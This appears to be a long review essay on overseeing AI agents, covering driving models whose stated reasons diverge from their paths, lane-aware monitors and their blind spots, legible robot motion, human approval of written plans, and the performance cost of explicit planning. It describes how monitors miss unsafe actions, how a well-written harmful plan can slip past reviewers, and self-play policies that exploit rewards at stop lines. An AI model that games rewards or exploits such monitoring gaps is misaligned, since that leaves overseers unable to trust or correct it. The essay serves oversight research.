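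Rescoring might not fully remove the difference between the figures, because Yu and colleagues left out unreliable reasons and included easy manoeuvres such as lane keeping, while Manalu and colleagues tested only left and right movements. Some of the failures Manalu and colleagues found are also hard to attribute to the road. When they digitally removed an object that the model had given as its reason, such as a parked truck, the model always stopped citing the object, but its new path didn't always carry out the new manoeuvre.

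### A monitor that follows the lane

Yu and colleagues turned the comparison into an automatic check. Their *lane-aware monitor* looks up the lanes near the car on a detailed map and picks the route that the planned path fits best:

$$\text{route} = \arg\min_{j} \sum_{k} e_{k,j}^2$$

Here $e_{k,j}$ is the sideways distance from point *k* of the path to the centre of route *j*. The monitor gives a judge, usually a language model, the path's distances from the chosen route, the car's speeds and positions, and the stated reason. The judge scores how well the path carries out the reason from 1 to 5, and the monitor raises an alarm at 1 or 2.

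With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching paths, for an F1 score of 0.82. Without the lane information, its F1 score was 0.61. The other three judges also did better with the lane information. The map's lane information evidently matters more than the choice of judge, since a small open model that had it outperformed Opus without it. A much simpler monitor that matched phrases to movements scored 0.38.

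The monitor works less well as a safety alarm. It flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but also 18 safe ones, so 72% of its alarms were false. A better judge wouldn't solve this, because most mismatches are harmless. Even a monitor that flagged every mismatch and nothing else would have raised 19 false alarms and 7 correct ones.

The test also can't catch an unsafe path that matches the stated reason, except by mistake. The other two unsafe paths matched their stated reasons, as did 5 out of 15 in an extra set that the researchers picked from hazardous scenes. For example, a car passes the test if its stated reason is to overtake and it then overtakes into danger. Finding such paths requires checking them against the road and the traffic, as Waymo does with its cars' proposed paths.

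The monitor would face harder conditions on the road than in this experiment, where people had already removed the unreliable reasons. Eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set of 150 came with unreliable reasons, so an overseer would also need a way to screen the reasons themselves. The monitor's evidence also omits the positions of other vehicles. When the stated reason was to keep a safe distance, the judge had to guess from the car's own speed whether it was keeping that distance, and sometimes took mild acceleration as a sign that the car was closing the gap.

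Speed is another problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had an F1 score of 0.78, typically took 3.75 seconds to check a plan. A car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres in that time. A decision model called Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities instead of text, took about a tenth of a second, but its F1 score was only 0.65.

With the small open model as judge, waiting for two mismatches in a row before raising an alarm increased the share of alarms that were right from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. That trade-off might be acceptable for choosing which drives an engineer should review, but it seems a poor one for deciding when to brake.

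### Training the reason and the path to agree

If a monitor can score agreement between reason and path after the fact, developers can also reward it during training. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves the driving, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. When they compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes, the path often improved while the reason stayed the same or got worse, so rewarding good paths evidently isn't enough to produce faithful reasons.

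They therefore trained a *critic*, a smaller model that checks a driving model's output step by step. It checks whether the scene description fits the images, the justification fits the description, and the chosen manoeuvre fits the justification. It then checks whether the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. Training rewarded the driving model for passing these checks and for staying close to a human driver's path.

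On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country that wasn't in the training data, all the links held in 61.4% of outputs, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for its path. The path fitted the justification in 71.1% of outputs, up from 59.1%. Foutter and colleagues say path error rose by about 5%, but the errors they report give a somewhat smaller increase. ADE rose from 4.17 to 4.32 metres in Germany, or 3.7%, and by 3.0% on scenes from the United States.

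An extra 16 centimetres of error looks small for that much more agreement, but the ADE can't show whether the car would crash more often. A large deviation from the human driver's path can be safe, while even a small one can make the car clip a cyclist. The researchers also scored the predicted paths without having the model drive them, so the test didn't measure how small errors might build up.

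The gain in agreement is uncertain too, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled the examples that trained the critic and graded the final results. The driving model may partly have learned to write what Gemini accepts. That probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of the examples, depending on the link. A comparison by people who hadn't seen Gemini's grades would be more convincing.

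Foutter and colleagues state that agreement between a model's stated reason and its path doesn't prove that the reason caused the path. They show that a model that produces its path entirely through its reasoning must pass all their checks, but that a model can also pass them while computing its path some other way. Their critic makes the stated reason a better forecast of the path, but the reason still may not explain why the model chose that path. Inserting false reasons into the trained model, as Nguyen and colleagues did with Alpamayo-1.5, would test whether the training also strengthened the causal link between reason and path.

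The researchers also tested the model on rare dangers by editing fires, falling cyclists and oncoming cars into 66 scenes. Both its reasoning and its path were appropriate in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only two scenes. Both models failed to respond properly in more than nine out of ten scenes, so neither the stated reason nor the path would have helped an overseer much with the hazards that matter most.

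Some developers are moving away from written reasons altogether. *LaST-VLA* (2026) cites evidence that writing them out can make a model's planning worse in some situations, and instead trains a model to do its intermediate reasoning in its activations. An overseer could still see the car's path, but would need a probe or similar tool to find out what led to it.

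## Whether people forecast machines better when shown clear motion or a plan

A pedestrian in front of a self-driving car has to guess what it will do from how it moves, because they can't see its planned path or stated reason. Roboticists have studied for more than a decade how machines can move so that people guess correctly. Someone who approves a software agent's written plan has a similar problem, since they also have to predict what the agent will do from the little it shows them.

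### Predictable motion and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the start of the motion. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups side by side. A straight reach is predictable, but its first half looks much the same for either cup. If the arm swings out to the right, an observer can tell early on that it is going for the right-hand cup, but someone who already knew that would have expected a straighter path.

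Both definitions assume that people interpret motion by inverse planning. The observer takes the robot to be roughly minimising some cost, such as time or effort, and works backwards from the motion to the goal that would make it sensible. If $C[\xi]$ is the cost of a path $\xi$ from the start *S*, someone who knows the goal *G* expects the cheapest path:

$$\xi_{\text{predictable}} = \arg\min_{\xi:\,S \to G} C[\xi]$$

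Someone who doesn't know the goal has seen only the path from *S* to the robot's current position *Q*, and gives each possible goal a probability:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\, P(G)$$

Here $V_G$ is the lowest possible cost of getting to *G* from a given position, and $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand. The fraction compares the cost of reaching *G* by way of the path so far with the cost of going there directly. A goal becomes less likely as the robot's path turns into a more wasteful way of reaching it. A legible path keeps the probability of the robot's real goal, $G_R$, as high as possible along the way:

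$$\xi_{\text{legible}} = \arg\max_{\xi:\,S \to G_R} \frac{\int P(G_R \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ is largest at the beginning, when the observer knows least.

Suppose there are two equally likely goals, A and B, each at a cost of 10 from the start, and the robot is going to A. On a direct path, it has spent 5 by the halfway point and needs another 5 to reach A or 5.5 to reach B. The cost already spent is the same for both goals and cancels out, so the observer's probability for A is

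$$\frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5}+e^{-5.5}} \approx 62\%$$

On an exaggerated path, the robot has travelled 5.5 units and needs another 5.2 to reach A or 7 to reach B. The probability of A is now about 86%, and the whole trip to A is 10.7 units long, 7% longer than the direct one.

These figures are for an attentive observer. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, model a distracted observer by dividing every cost by a number λ, which makes the goals look more alike. With λ at 2, the observer gives goal A a 56% probability after seeing the direct path and 71% after seeing the exaggerated one. In this model, a distracted person watching the exaggerated path predicts the goal better than an attentive person watching the direct path.

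Legible and predictable motion are sometimes the same. If a robot in a corridor can only be heading for one end or the other, the most efficient path also makes its destination obvious. Legible and predictable motion differ when several goals lie in similar directions.

Real observers probably don't do all this calculation. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations with Plan Predictability Bias* (2018) assumes that in complicated situations people consider only a few plans, and favour those they can easily predict. People also tolerate only so much exaggeration in a robot's motion. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far their planner could depart from the expected path. Without the limit, their formula would keep rewarding wider swings as long as they made the other goals look less likely. Exaggeration made the motion more legible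 within the limit, but beyond it, novice users were confused and became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

### How much better people guess

Experiments by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa supported the prediction that legibility and predictability can conflict. Participants watched the first part of a recorded reaching motion, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. Later studies had people control a robot or guess a whole sequence of actions.

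The largest gain comes from a study of shared control, in which a person steers a robot with a joystick while the robot infers the person's goal and helps. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 20 people with a simulated robot that could go to either of two objects placed close together. They paused each trial halfway and asked which object the robot had inferred as the goal. People answered correctly in 54% of trials with ordinary, efficient assistance, which is barely better than chance, compared with 96% with moderately legible assistance and 99% with strongly legible assistance.

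That test was very favourable because there were only two goals, and the researchers had placed them to make efficient motion ambiguous. Unlike a pedestrian, the participants also knew which object they wanted, so anyone who assumed that the robot had understood would have been right whenever it had.

In a second experiment, 15 people used a real robot arm. Legible assistance reduced their joystick effort by 27% but made the task take 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). People presumably let go of the joystick sooner because they could see the robot was going the right way. The researchers didn't test a robot that was confident but wrong. Clear motion might then help people notice the mistake, but the robot also takes more control when it is confident, so the mistake could be harder to correct.

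Legibility conveys a goal, whereas an overseer often knows the goal and wants to know the steps. A passenger knows that a taxi is going to the airport, for example, but not which way it will go. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, therefore defined *t-predictability*, the probability that an observer who knows the goal *G* and has seen the first *t* actions can guess all the rest:

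$$\mathcal{P}_t = P(a_{t+1}, \dots, a_T \mid S, G, a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

This closely resembles the action forecast that Chung and colleagues asked of their predictors in Sokoban, except that the forecaster is a person who knows the robot's goal. Fisac and colleagues again assume that people expect efficient plans. Suppose a robot has to visit several targets, and after its first stop the three sensible orders for the rest have costs of 10, 10.2 and 10.5. An observer gives the lowest-cost order a probability of only about 41%. If a different first stop leaves orders with costs of 11, 13 and 14, the lowest-cost order gets 84%. The robot can therefore make itself easier to forecast by choosing a slightly less efficient first stop.

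In an online experiment, 200 people (after 42 others were excluded) each watched a robot visit zero, one or two of five or six targets and then guessed the order of the rest. They guessed significantly better when the robot had planned for the number of targets they would see than when it took the shortest route. An inverse planning model's predictions of people's success rates had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual rates, so the model seems to describe people well in this task. But the researchers picked layouts where they expected this kind of planning to help most, and with at most six targets, the task didn't test whether people can forecast longer plans, such as twenty steps ahead.

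A *t*-predictable robot changes its plan to make it easier to guess, avoiding routes that people would find hard to anticipate, whereas a written plan can describe any route, however odd. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that robots could also tell people their plans, but argue that speech or text may not suit a busy factory or a street.

### Working next to the robot

Better guesses about a robot's goal don't always make people faster. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. The robot's motion was legible, predictable, or merely "functional", meaning it reached the cup without hitting anything.

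When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the whole order didn't take significantly less time. Some people who had guessed early looked back at the robot to make sure, and lost part of the time they had saved. When the cups were far enough apart for any efficient reach to be clear, the two kinds of motion worked equally well.

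Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the motion designed to match their expectations, and some called the legible motion direct or efficient. The researchers then asked 16 other people, who didn't have to infer the robot's goal, to imagine the motion before watching it. About 70% of their choices favoured the motion designed to match expectations. People who found a motion easy to work with seem to have decided afterwards that they would have expected it. If so, users' ratings of how predictable an agent is are a poor test of whether they can forecast its behaviour.

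One participant noticed that the robot took the cups in the same order each time, and could then predict the right cup almost at once, even when the motion was misleading. Knowing the robot's habit was more useful than reading its movements, at least while the habit lasted.

Goyal and colleagues studied a setting closer to a street. In the first of two experiments, 45 people repeatedly walked along a two-metre-wide hallway while a robot came the other way. The researchers compared five controllers. One signalled the robot's destination, three signalled the side on which it would pass, and one signalled nothing. Two of the three that signalled a side also adapted to the side the person seemed to prefer.

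For each encounter, the researchers later calculated how long before coming closest the two were on course to pass each other at a comfortable distance. The table gives this time and people's average rating of the robot's competence on a scale from 1 to 9.

| What the robot signalled | Comfortable course settled before closest point | Competence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, adaptive (based on joint motion) | 1.63 s | 5.75 |
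| Passing side, adaptive (based on target points) | 1.16 s | 5.66 |
| Passing side, fixed at random | 1.22 s | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 4.62 |

People could already see that the robot was going to the other end, so signalling its destination was useless here. They needed to know which side it would take. Similarly, knowing whether a self-driving car will stop at the crossing helps a pedestrian much more than knowing that it's going to the airport.

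However, the times in the table don't directly measure how well people forecast the robot. They are calculated from the movements of both the robot and the person, so a robot that moves aside early gets a better score even if the person hasn't guessed anything. The adaptive controllers also did more to avoid collisions, which people would find pleasant even if it didn't help them predict the robot. When the researchers asked people whether they could tell quickly and accurately where the robot wanted to go, they found no significant differences between the controllers. The fixed controller is the best evidence for signalling itself, because it didn't give way to people's preferences and still settled encounters early.

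In the second experiment, another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions on a phone. Unlike the first group, they didn't rate the controllers significantly differently. But they walked more smoothly with one of the adaptive controllers than with the controller that signalled nothing, and encounters still settled earlier with both adaptive controllers. The researchers predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but didn't find this. Still, distracted people may respond to clear motion without being able to say afterwards that it was clear.

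### Deciding when to intervene

The study closest to oversight found no clear benefit from legibility. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes and pushed the arm onto a new course if they thought it was about to make a mistake. The arm moved legibly, predictably or in a deliberately misleading way, and it was on course to succeed in either 25% or 75% of trials.

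Legible motion had no significant effect on how accurately people told failures from successes, and the researchers found no evidence that it made people intervene earlier. With only ten people in each of the six conditions, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Another possible reason is that people had plenty of time. With legible or predictable motion, they usually intervened after more than 13 seconds, with only 4% to 16% of the path left on average. Someone who can wait until the arm is almost over the wrong hole doesn't need to know early where it is going, unlike a passenger in a car that is about to run a red light.

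The robot also missed every hole in half of its failures, often landing near the correct one. Motion that clearly shows which hole the robot is aiming for may do little to reveal an error of a few centimetres.

Wang and colleagues' other main result is harder to trust. They report that people missed 11.3% of the less competent robot's failures and only 2.8% of the more competent one's. The less competent robot was on course to fail in 75% of trials. If people missed 11.3% of those failures and wrongly corrected 2.0% of the successes, about a quarter of the trials they left alone would be failures, but the paper gives 4.1%. The figures would roughly fit if the labels had been swapped between the share of failures that people missed and the share of left-alone trials that were failures. In that case, people missed a larger share of the more competent robot's failures, which would suggest that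 people relax when a machine usually gets things right, as the researchers originally hypothesized. The finding on legibility doesn't depend on the labels, because legibility had no significant effect on either measure.

### Crowded tables and awkward angles

Most of these experiments offered people very few possible goals. In *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024), 40 people watched robots reach for objects on a table and guessed the target when the motion stopped partway. One table held five objects in a row, and the other held 20 in a jumble. For both legible planners tested, people's guesses were significantly further from the right object on the crowded table.

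Some of this drop occurs because a random guess is right one time in five on the tidy table but only one time in 20 on the crowded one. An overseer would face the same difficulty. The researchers' new planner, which steers the arm away from everything except its target, beat the established one on the crowded table but did no better on the tidy one. A test on the tidy table alone therefore wouldn't have shown which planner people would understand better in a real workshop. Many participants also found the new planner's sharp turns confusing and asked for smoother motion.

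The formulas for legibility are only a rough guide to what people see. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten of them with people's guesses. They showed 640 people parts of eight handmade robot motions, and 102 people two simulated motions from three angles. In the first test, the correlations between the formulas' scores and how often people guessed correctly were mostly around 0.5 in size. Only one formula did much better, and its scores were computed using people's guesses.

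The viewing angle also made a difference, and most of the formulas ignore it. A swerve that is obvious from one kerb may be hard to see from the other, or from directly ahead, so a car with several pedestrians around it might have to choose which of them to make its movements clear to. A written or displayed plan doesn't have this problem, but someone has to look at it. Liu and Li's team chose motion over a display partly because a display would divide the user's attention.

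### Clear motion without a planner

Most of the robots in these experiments were planners, and the experiments mainly compared planners that had different objectives. The five controllers in the hallway, for instance, all used the same method to predict and compare possible movements, and differed in what the robot's movement was meant to convey. The results therefore show that what a robot optimises affects how clear it is, but not that a robot has to plan in order to be clear.

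The tea experiment shows that a robot can plan its motion and still be hard to read. The functional motion came from a planner that searched for a collision-free path, and people found it by far the hardest to interpret. Some thought the robot was choosing at random or trying to trick them. The researchers had picked the least legible of a small set of the planner's paths, so the result exaggerates how hard such a planner's motion usually is to read. Still, an engineer with access to the robot's computer could have read the whole path in advance, even though the person beside the robot had little idea which cup it would take.

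Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train an agent to move legibly, which produces a policy that doesn't need to search for a path when it acts. In a method by Busch and others, reviewed by Wallkotter and colleagues, a person watches the robot and guesses its goal, and the reward depends on how quickly and accurately the person guesses. The robot learns from people's reactions, so it doesn't need a formula for how they interpret motion. Another method, by Bied and Chetouani, replaces the person with an artificial observer and rewards the agent for motion that lets the observer infer its goal.

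So legibility doesn't seem to require explicit planning, but there is little evidence that trained policies achieve it outside simple tasks. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues note that Bied and Chetouani tested their method in an abstract graphical environment without human participants. Even Chetouani, writing with Amirian and Abrini in *Legibot* (2024), says that reinforcement-learning methods have yet to generalise to new real-world situations.

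The choice of reward could also make robots harder to read. Wallkotter and colleagues found that every reward-based formula they tested gave lower scores as people's guesses got better. These formulas penalise long paths, and people guessed better after seeing more of the path. This suggests that the penalty can easily outweigh the part that rewards clarity, and a robot trained this way might learn to move quickly and ambiguously. The result doesn't prove that such robots would be hard to read, because the comparison included unfinished motions.

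To test whether planning itself helps observers, researchers would need to train a planner and a reactive agent on the same task with the same reward for clarity, then have people forecast each agent from its motion alone. If people also saw the planner's rollouts, the experiment would be testing the value of a readable plan, a separate advantage that the reactive agent can't offer.

### Learning a machine's habits

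People can also learn to forecast a machine by watching what it has done before. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, developed a way to choose which examples to show them. Their system models how a person would infer a simulated car's objective, which balances several concerns, from the car's behaviour. It then shows the person the situations that narrow down the possibilities most. For example, watching a tight merge in front of a lorry could teach a viewer a great deal about whether the car gives more weight to speed or to keeping its distance, while watching it drive along an empty road would teach them almost nothing about this.

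The method works for a car of any design, as long as something like an objective explains its behaviour. Huang and colleagues found that they had to allow for people making inexact inferences, and concluded that researchers need better models of how people extrapolate from examples. The lack of such models is a serious problem for an overseer, who most needs to know what the car will do in situations the examples didn't cover.

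The assumption that an agent has a stable objective can also fail. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) studies the reverse problem, in which a self-driving car predicts a human driver. The car can assume that the driver is pursuing goals, or it can treat the driver as a black box and learn patterns from data. The researchers tested the goal-based approach with both ideal and wrong assumptions about the driver, because they thought the assumptions would inevitably be wrong in practice. A person forecasting a car has the same choice. Treating the car as a sensible driver requires few examples, but it gives a bad forecast if the car has learned something strange, such as always following the vehicle ahead.

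People may be especially prone to this mistake with machines. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict whether spacecraft landings in a computer game would succeed. Participants were worse at predicting an AI player's landings than a human player's. They also underestimated this difference and sometimes overrated their own skill at predicting. The study used only one game and gave participants no plan to read, so it can't show whether a plan would have removed the difference. But it suggests that overseers who feel able to anticipate an agent should check that feeling against a record of their own forecasts.

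### Approving a written plan

A written plan removes much of this guesswork because the reader doesn't have to infer the goal or the steps from motion. It also creates a risk that the reader will judge the agent by how sensible the plan sounds.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used a language-model agent for six everyday tasks with different levels of risk, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulated environment. The researchers varied how much people took part in the planning and execution. The ag

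 could work well when the plan was good and people took part in the execution where necessary. However, people easily misjudged how far to trust an agent whose plan seemed plausible.

This fits with what happens when agents act on their plans. Oota and colleagues, using a language model as the judge, found that how sensible a plan looks poorly predicts whether it will succeed. A driving model can also give a good reason and then take a path that doesn't match it. People who watch only the planning stage miss both problems.

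Suppose 10% of an agent's plans contain a harmful step, and a careful reviewer rejects 60% of those plans and 5% of the harmless ones. Of every 1,000 plans, the reviewer approves 40 harmful and 855 harmless ones. An approved plan therefore has a 95.5% chance of being harmless, up from 90% before review.

Now suppose the harmful plans are well written and the reviewer rejects only 20% of them. The reviewer then approves 80 harmful plans and the same 855 harmless ones, so an approved plan has a 91.4% chance of being harmless. The review has achieved almost nothing, but the reviewer probably feels much more confident after reading each approved plan and finding nothing wrong with it. Both this figure and the earlier 95.5% apply only if the agent follows the plan.

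The tea experiment suggests one way this confidence could arise. Participants mistook motion that was easy to work with for motion they had expected all along. Readers might similarly mistake a plan that is easy to follow for one they would have written themselves, and check it less closely. Nobody seems to have tested this directly with written plans. A test would be useful because the usual advice is to make plans as clear as possible, and clarity doesn't help readers find a harmful step if they have stopped looking for one.

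Doubt can help people catch wrong guesses. Some participants in the tea experiment looked back at the robot after guessing its goal, which took extra time but would have let them catch a mistake. Users can similarly check a written plan against the agent's first few actions. If the plan starts with a database backup, the user can look for the backup file before letting the agent continue.

Experiments on plan approval should therefore measure forecasts as well as trust. Researchers could give two groups the same agent, show only one group its plan, and ask both what the agent will do next and whether it will cause a particular kind of harm. Some plans would have to be harmful, and in some runs the agent would have to depart from a harmless plan. If the group that sees the plan forecasts better than the other group when the agent follows it, but worse when the agent doesn't, that group has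 learned to believe the plan. To be safer overseers, people would also have to notice when the plan no longer predicts what the agent will do.

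## What a planning requirement costs in capability

A rule that agents must plan openly could make them worse. Searching takes computing time before each action, and training a world model takes extra effort. An agent that must follow its plan may fail when something unexpected happens, and one that must make its plan readable may use capacity on details that don't help it act. But planning also makes some agents much more successful, so whether the requirement makes agents worse overall depends on the task.

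### Sokoban, where planning pays

In the forecasting study by Chung and colleagues, the explicit planner Thinker solved more Sokoban levels than the other three agents. But the two explicit planners took longer to train. On a single A100 GPU, training took about seven days for MuZero and three for Thinker, compared with two for the DRC and one for IMPALA. The true gap may be larger, because the DRC and IMPALA times may include training the world models that the researchers added for their forecasting tests.

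The original work on Thinker gives a better idea of how much of the agent's success comes from planning. Chung and colleagues trained agents with the same learning algorithm for 50 million frames. Agents that could query a world model solved 94.5% of levels, compared with 56.7% for agents without one.

However, the DRC solved 93% after the same number of frames. None of the other methods compared, including MuZero, solved more than 45%. Bush and colleagues also cite the DRC as outperforming MuZero in Sokoban. So a hidden planner can nearly match the best open one, and an open planner can do badly. The DRC may be a special case, because its grid-shaped memory suits Sokoban unusually well.

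On 57 Atari games, adding planning to one algorithm raised its median score from 102% of human level to 261%. But Rainbow, an established agent that doesn't plan, scored 223%, so developers could get most of that gain by choosing a better reactive agent. The benefit of planning was largest in shooting games, where it probably helps to predict where fast-moving objects will go.

Making the plans readable does not seem to have made agents worse at Sokoban, even with the penalty that made the world model keep track of the blue square. In the earlier Thinker experiments, agents did better when their world model had to predict the visible board than when it only had to predict things like rewards and values. The board probably gives the network more to learn from, since most moves in Sokoban earn almost the same reward.

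Making agents more readable reduced performance slightly in some other settings. Training a driving model to give reasons that agree with its path raised its path error by up to 5%, and legible assistance from a robot arm made a task take 12% longer. These comparisons all start with one kind of agent and make it more readable. They don't measure how much performance developers would lose if they had to replace the best agent for a task because it had no readable plan.

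### The time available for each action

A Sokoban board doesn't change while the agent plans, but traffic keeps moving while a car does. If one pass through the car's network takes 10 milliseconds, a search with 100 simulated steps, run one after another, takes a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. A car that replans ten times a second has only 100 milliseconds for each search, enough for ten steps.

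Designers can reduce the number of steps. Thinker did as well in Sokoban with nine imagined steps before each move as with 19, whereas Chung and colleagues cite an earlier tree search that needed 2,000 simulations to play well. Thinker's nine steps would take 90 milliseconds in the example if each needed a single pass, but each step runs both the world model and the agent's network, so the car would probably miss its deadline.

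Longer time steps also help. An overseer who needs two and a half seconds of warning could get it from nine steps of 0.3 seconds each, which would also take 90 milliseconds to compute. That leaves time for only one rollout, so a car couldn't search over alternatives, but it could use a reactive network to propose a path and run the world model once to check it. The overseer would still get a predicted position for each step.

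The numbers are only illustrative, since using a smaller network or running several simulations in parallel would change them. But they show why the extra computation can make an agent less safe. An extra second of planning slows down a warehouse robot, but it may cause a car to hit someone.

### Moving the search into training

Developers can avoid this delay by training a network to imitate the results of a search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried this with chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Then they trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict those estimates. To play, the network rates every legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without looking further ahead.

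The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the chess site Lichess. Memorisation can't explain this rating, because almost every game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data.

The network was much weaker against other programs. In a tournament between them, it was rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data was rated 2711. By the Elo formula, the network would score about 9% of the points on average in games against that version. The researchers concluded that a network could learn a good approximation of the search, but not a perfect one.

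They also tested two programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with their usual search and with parts of their networks alone. These are the tournament ratings:

| Program | Move probabilities alone | Value estimates alone | 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added at least 440 rating points to each program. With a gap of 440, Leela's value network would be expected to score only about 7% of the available points in games against the full program. This comparison is a little unfair to the networks, because their designers built them to work with a search and favoured fast estimates over the most accurate ones. The results also date from 2024, and newer networks may have narrowed the gap. Still, these programs would have been far weaker if search had been banned, and the only drawback of requiring it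 would have been slower play.

Imitating a search doesn't eliminate the computation it requires either. Producing Stockfish's estimates for the training data would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. The developer only has to do this once, and every later move takes little compute.

This leaves an overseer without a plan to inspect. Stockfish can show the line of play it expects, but the network gives only an estimated chance of winning for each move. These estimates are a kind of Q-value, and Yau and colleagues pointed out that many different futures could produce the same Q-value.

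### Driving without a planner

The best chess programs still search, but in simulated driving, a network that doesn't search has beaten systems that experts designed by hand. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without human driving data. They used a simulator called Gigaflow, where up to 150 copies of the policy share the road and learn from one another. The policy takes in a description of nearby lanes, lights and vehicles, and computes an action in a single pass through a small network.

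The policy trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days on eight A100s. The researchers estimate the cost at less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 in total. Without further training, the policy then beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. The last two use scenes from real drives. On nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The researchers reviewed these collisions and blamed none on the policy.

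More recently, *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar policy from Applied Intuition, trained in simulation on real street maps. The policy had no planner to fall back on, and it scored highest on both a standard set of nuPlan scenarios and InterPlan, a set of rarer and more difficult ones. Applied Intuition sells driving software and simulation tools, so it has an interest in this approach. Still, policies without a planner now get the best results on these benchmarks, and anyone who wants to require open planning has to account for that.

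However, these benchmarks are a poor test of what an overseer cares about. NuPlan's score ignores red-light violations and strongly rewards progress, so running a red light can raise a policy's score. The policies also receive a list of the objects around them, whereas a real car must detect them with cameras and other sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that nobody can claim their results hold on real roads until someone transfers the policy to a car.

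*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a separate attempt to build on Gigaflow, in which a team trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them in real traffic. The policies scored lower than Gigaflow's. They ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. A check on each planned path could catch the first two problems, but these policies don't produce planned paths.

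The Gigaflow policy may plan in its activations. When the researchers placed an obstruction 156 metres ahead, it took another route, and they describe its behaviour as long-horizon planning. A well-trained reaction to distant obstacles might look the same, and nobody seems to have tested the policy for internal planning with probes and interventions, as Bush and colleagues did for the DRC.

An overseer could also forecast this policy by simulation. NuPlan requires each system to submit a path, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran their policy forward for 0.3 seconds, with copies of it controlling everyone else, and submitted the result. At 50 km/h, that covers only about four metres. A longer run would take little compute because the network is so small, but the forecast would depend more and more on whether real drivers behave like copies of the policy.

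*SPACeR* (2025) warns that driving policies trained through self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. To address this, it rewards the policy for driving in ways that are likely under a model of human driving. This could make a car easier for a pedestrian to forecast without giving it a planner, but it limits how far the car can improve on human driving.

### World models that leave no plan

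Some agents get much of the benefit of a world model without using it to plan. In Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, developed at Google DeepMind, the world model serves as a practice ground. Training has three phases:

1. The world model learns from recorded video to predict what happens after each action.
2. The researchers add a policy, which learns to imitate the recorded actions, and a part that predicts rewards.
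3. The policy practises inside the world model and learns from the predicted rewards, without touching the real environment.

When the trained agent acts, the policy picks an action directly from the network's representation of the situation. It doesn't compare imagined futures first, so an overseer has no candidate plans to read.

The method works well for long tasks. Obtaining diamonds in the video game Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it after learning only from recordings. An earlier version was the first to find diamonds without human data, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), but it had to learn by playing the game. Practising in a world model is especially attractive for robots, since a half-trained robot can break things or hurt people.

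Dreamer's approach doesn't always replace planning. In the Thinker comparison, the earlier version of Dreamer was among the methods that solved no more than 45% of levels in Sokoban, a game where looking ahead is particularly useful.

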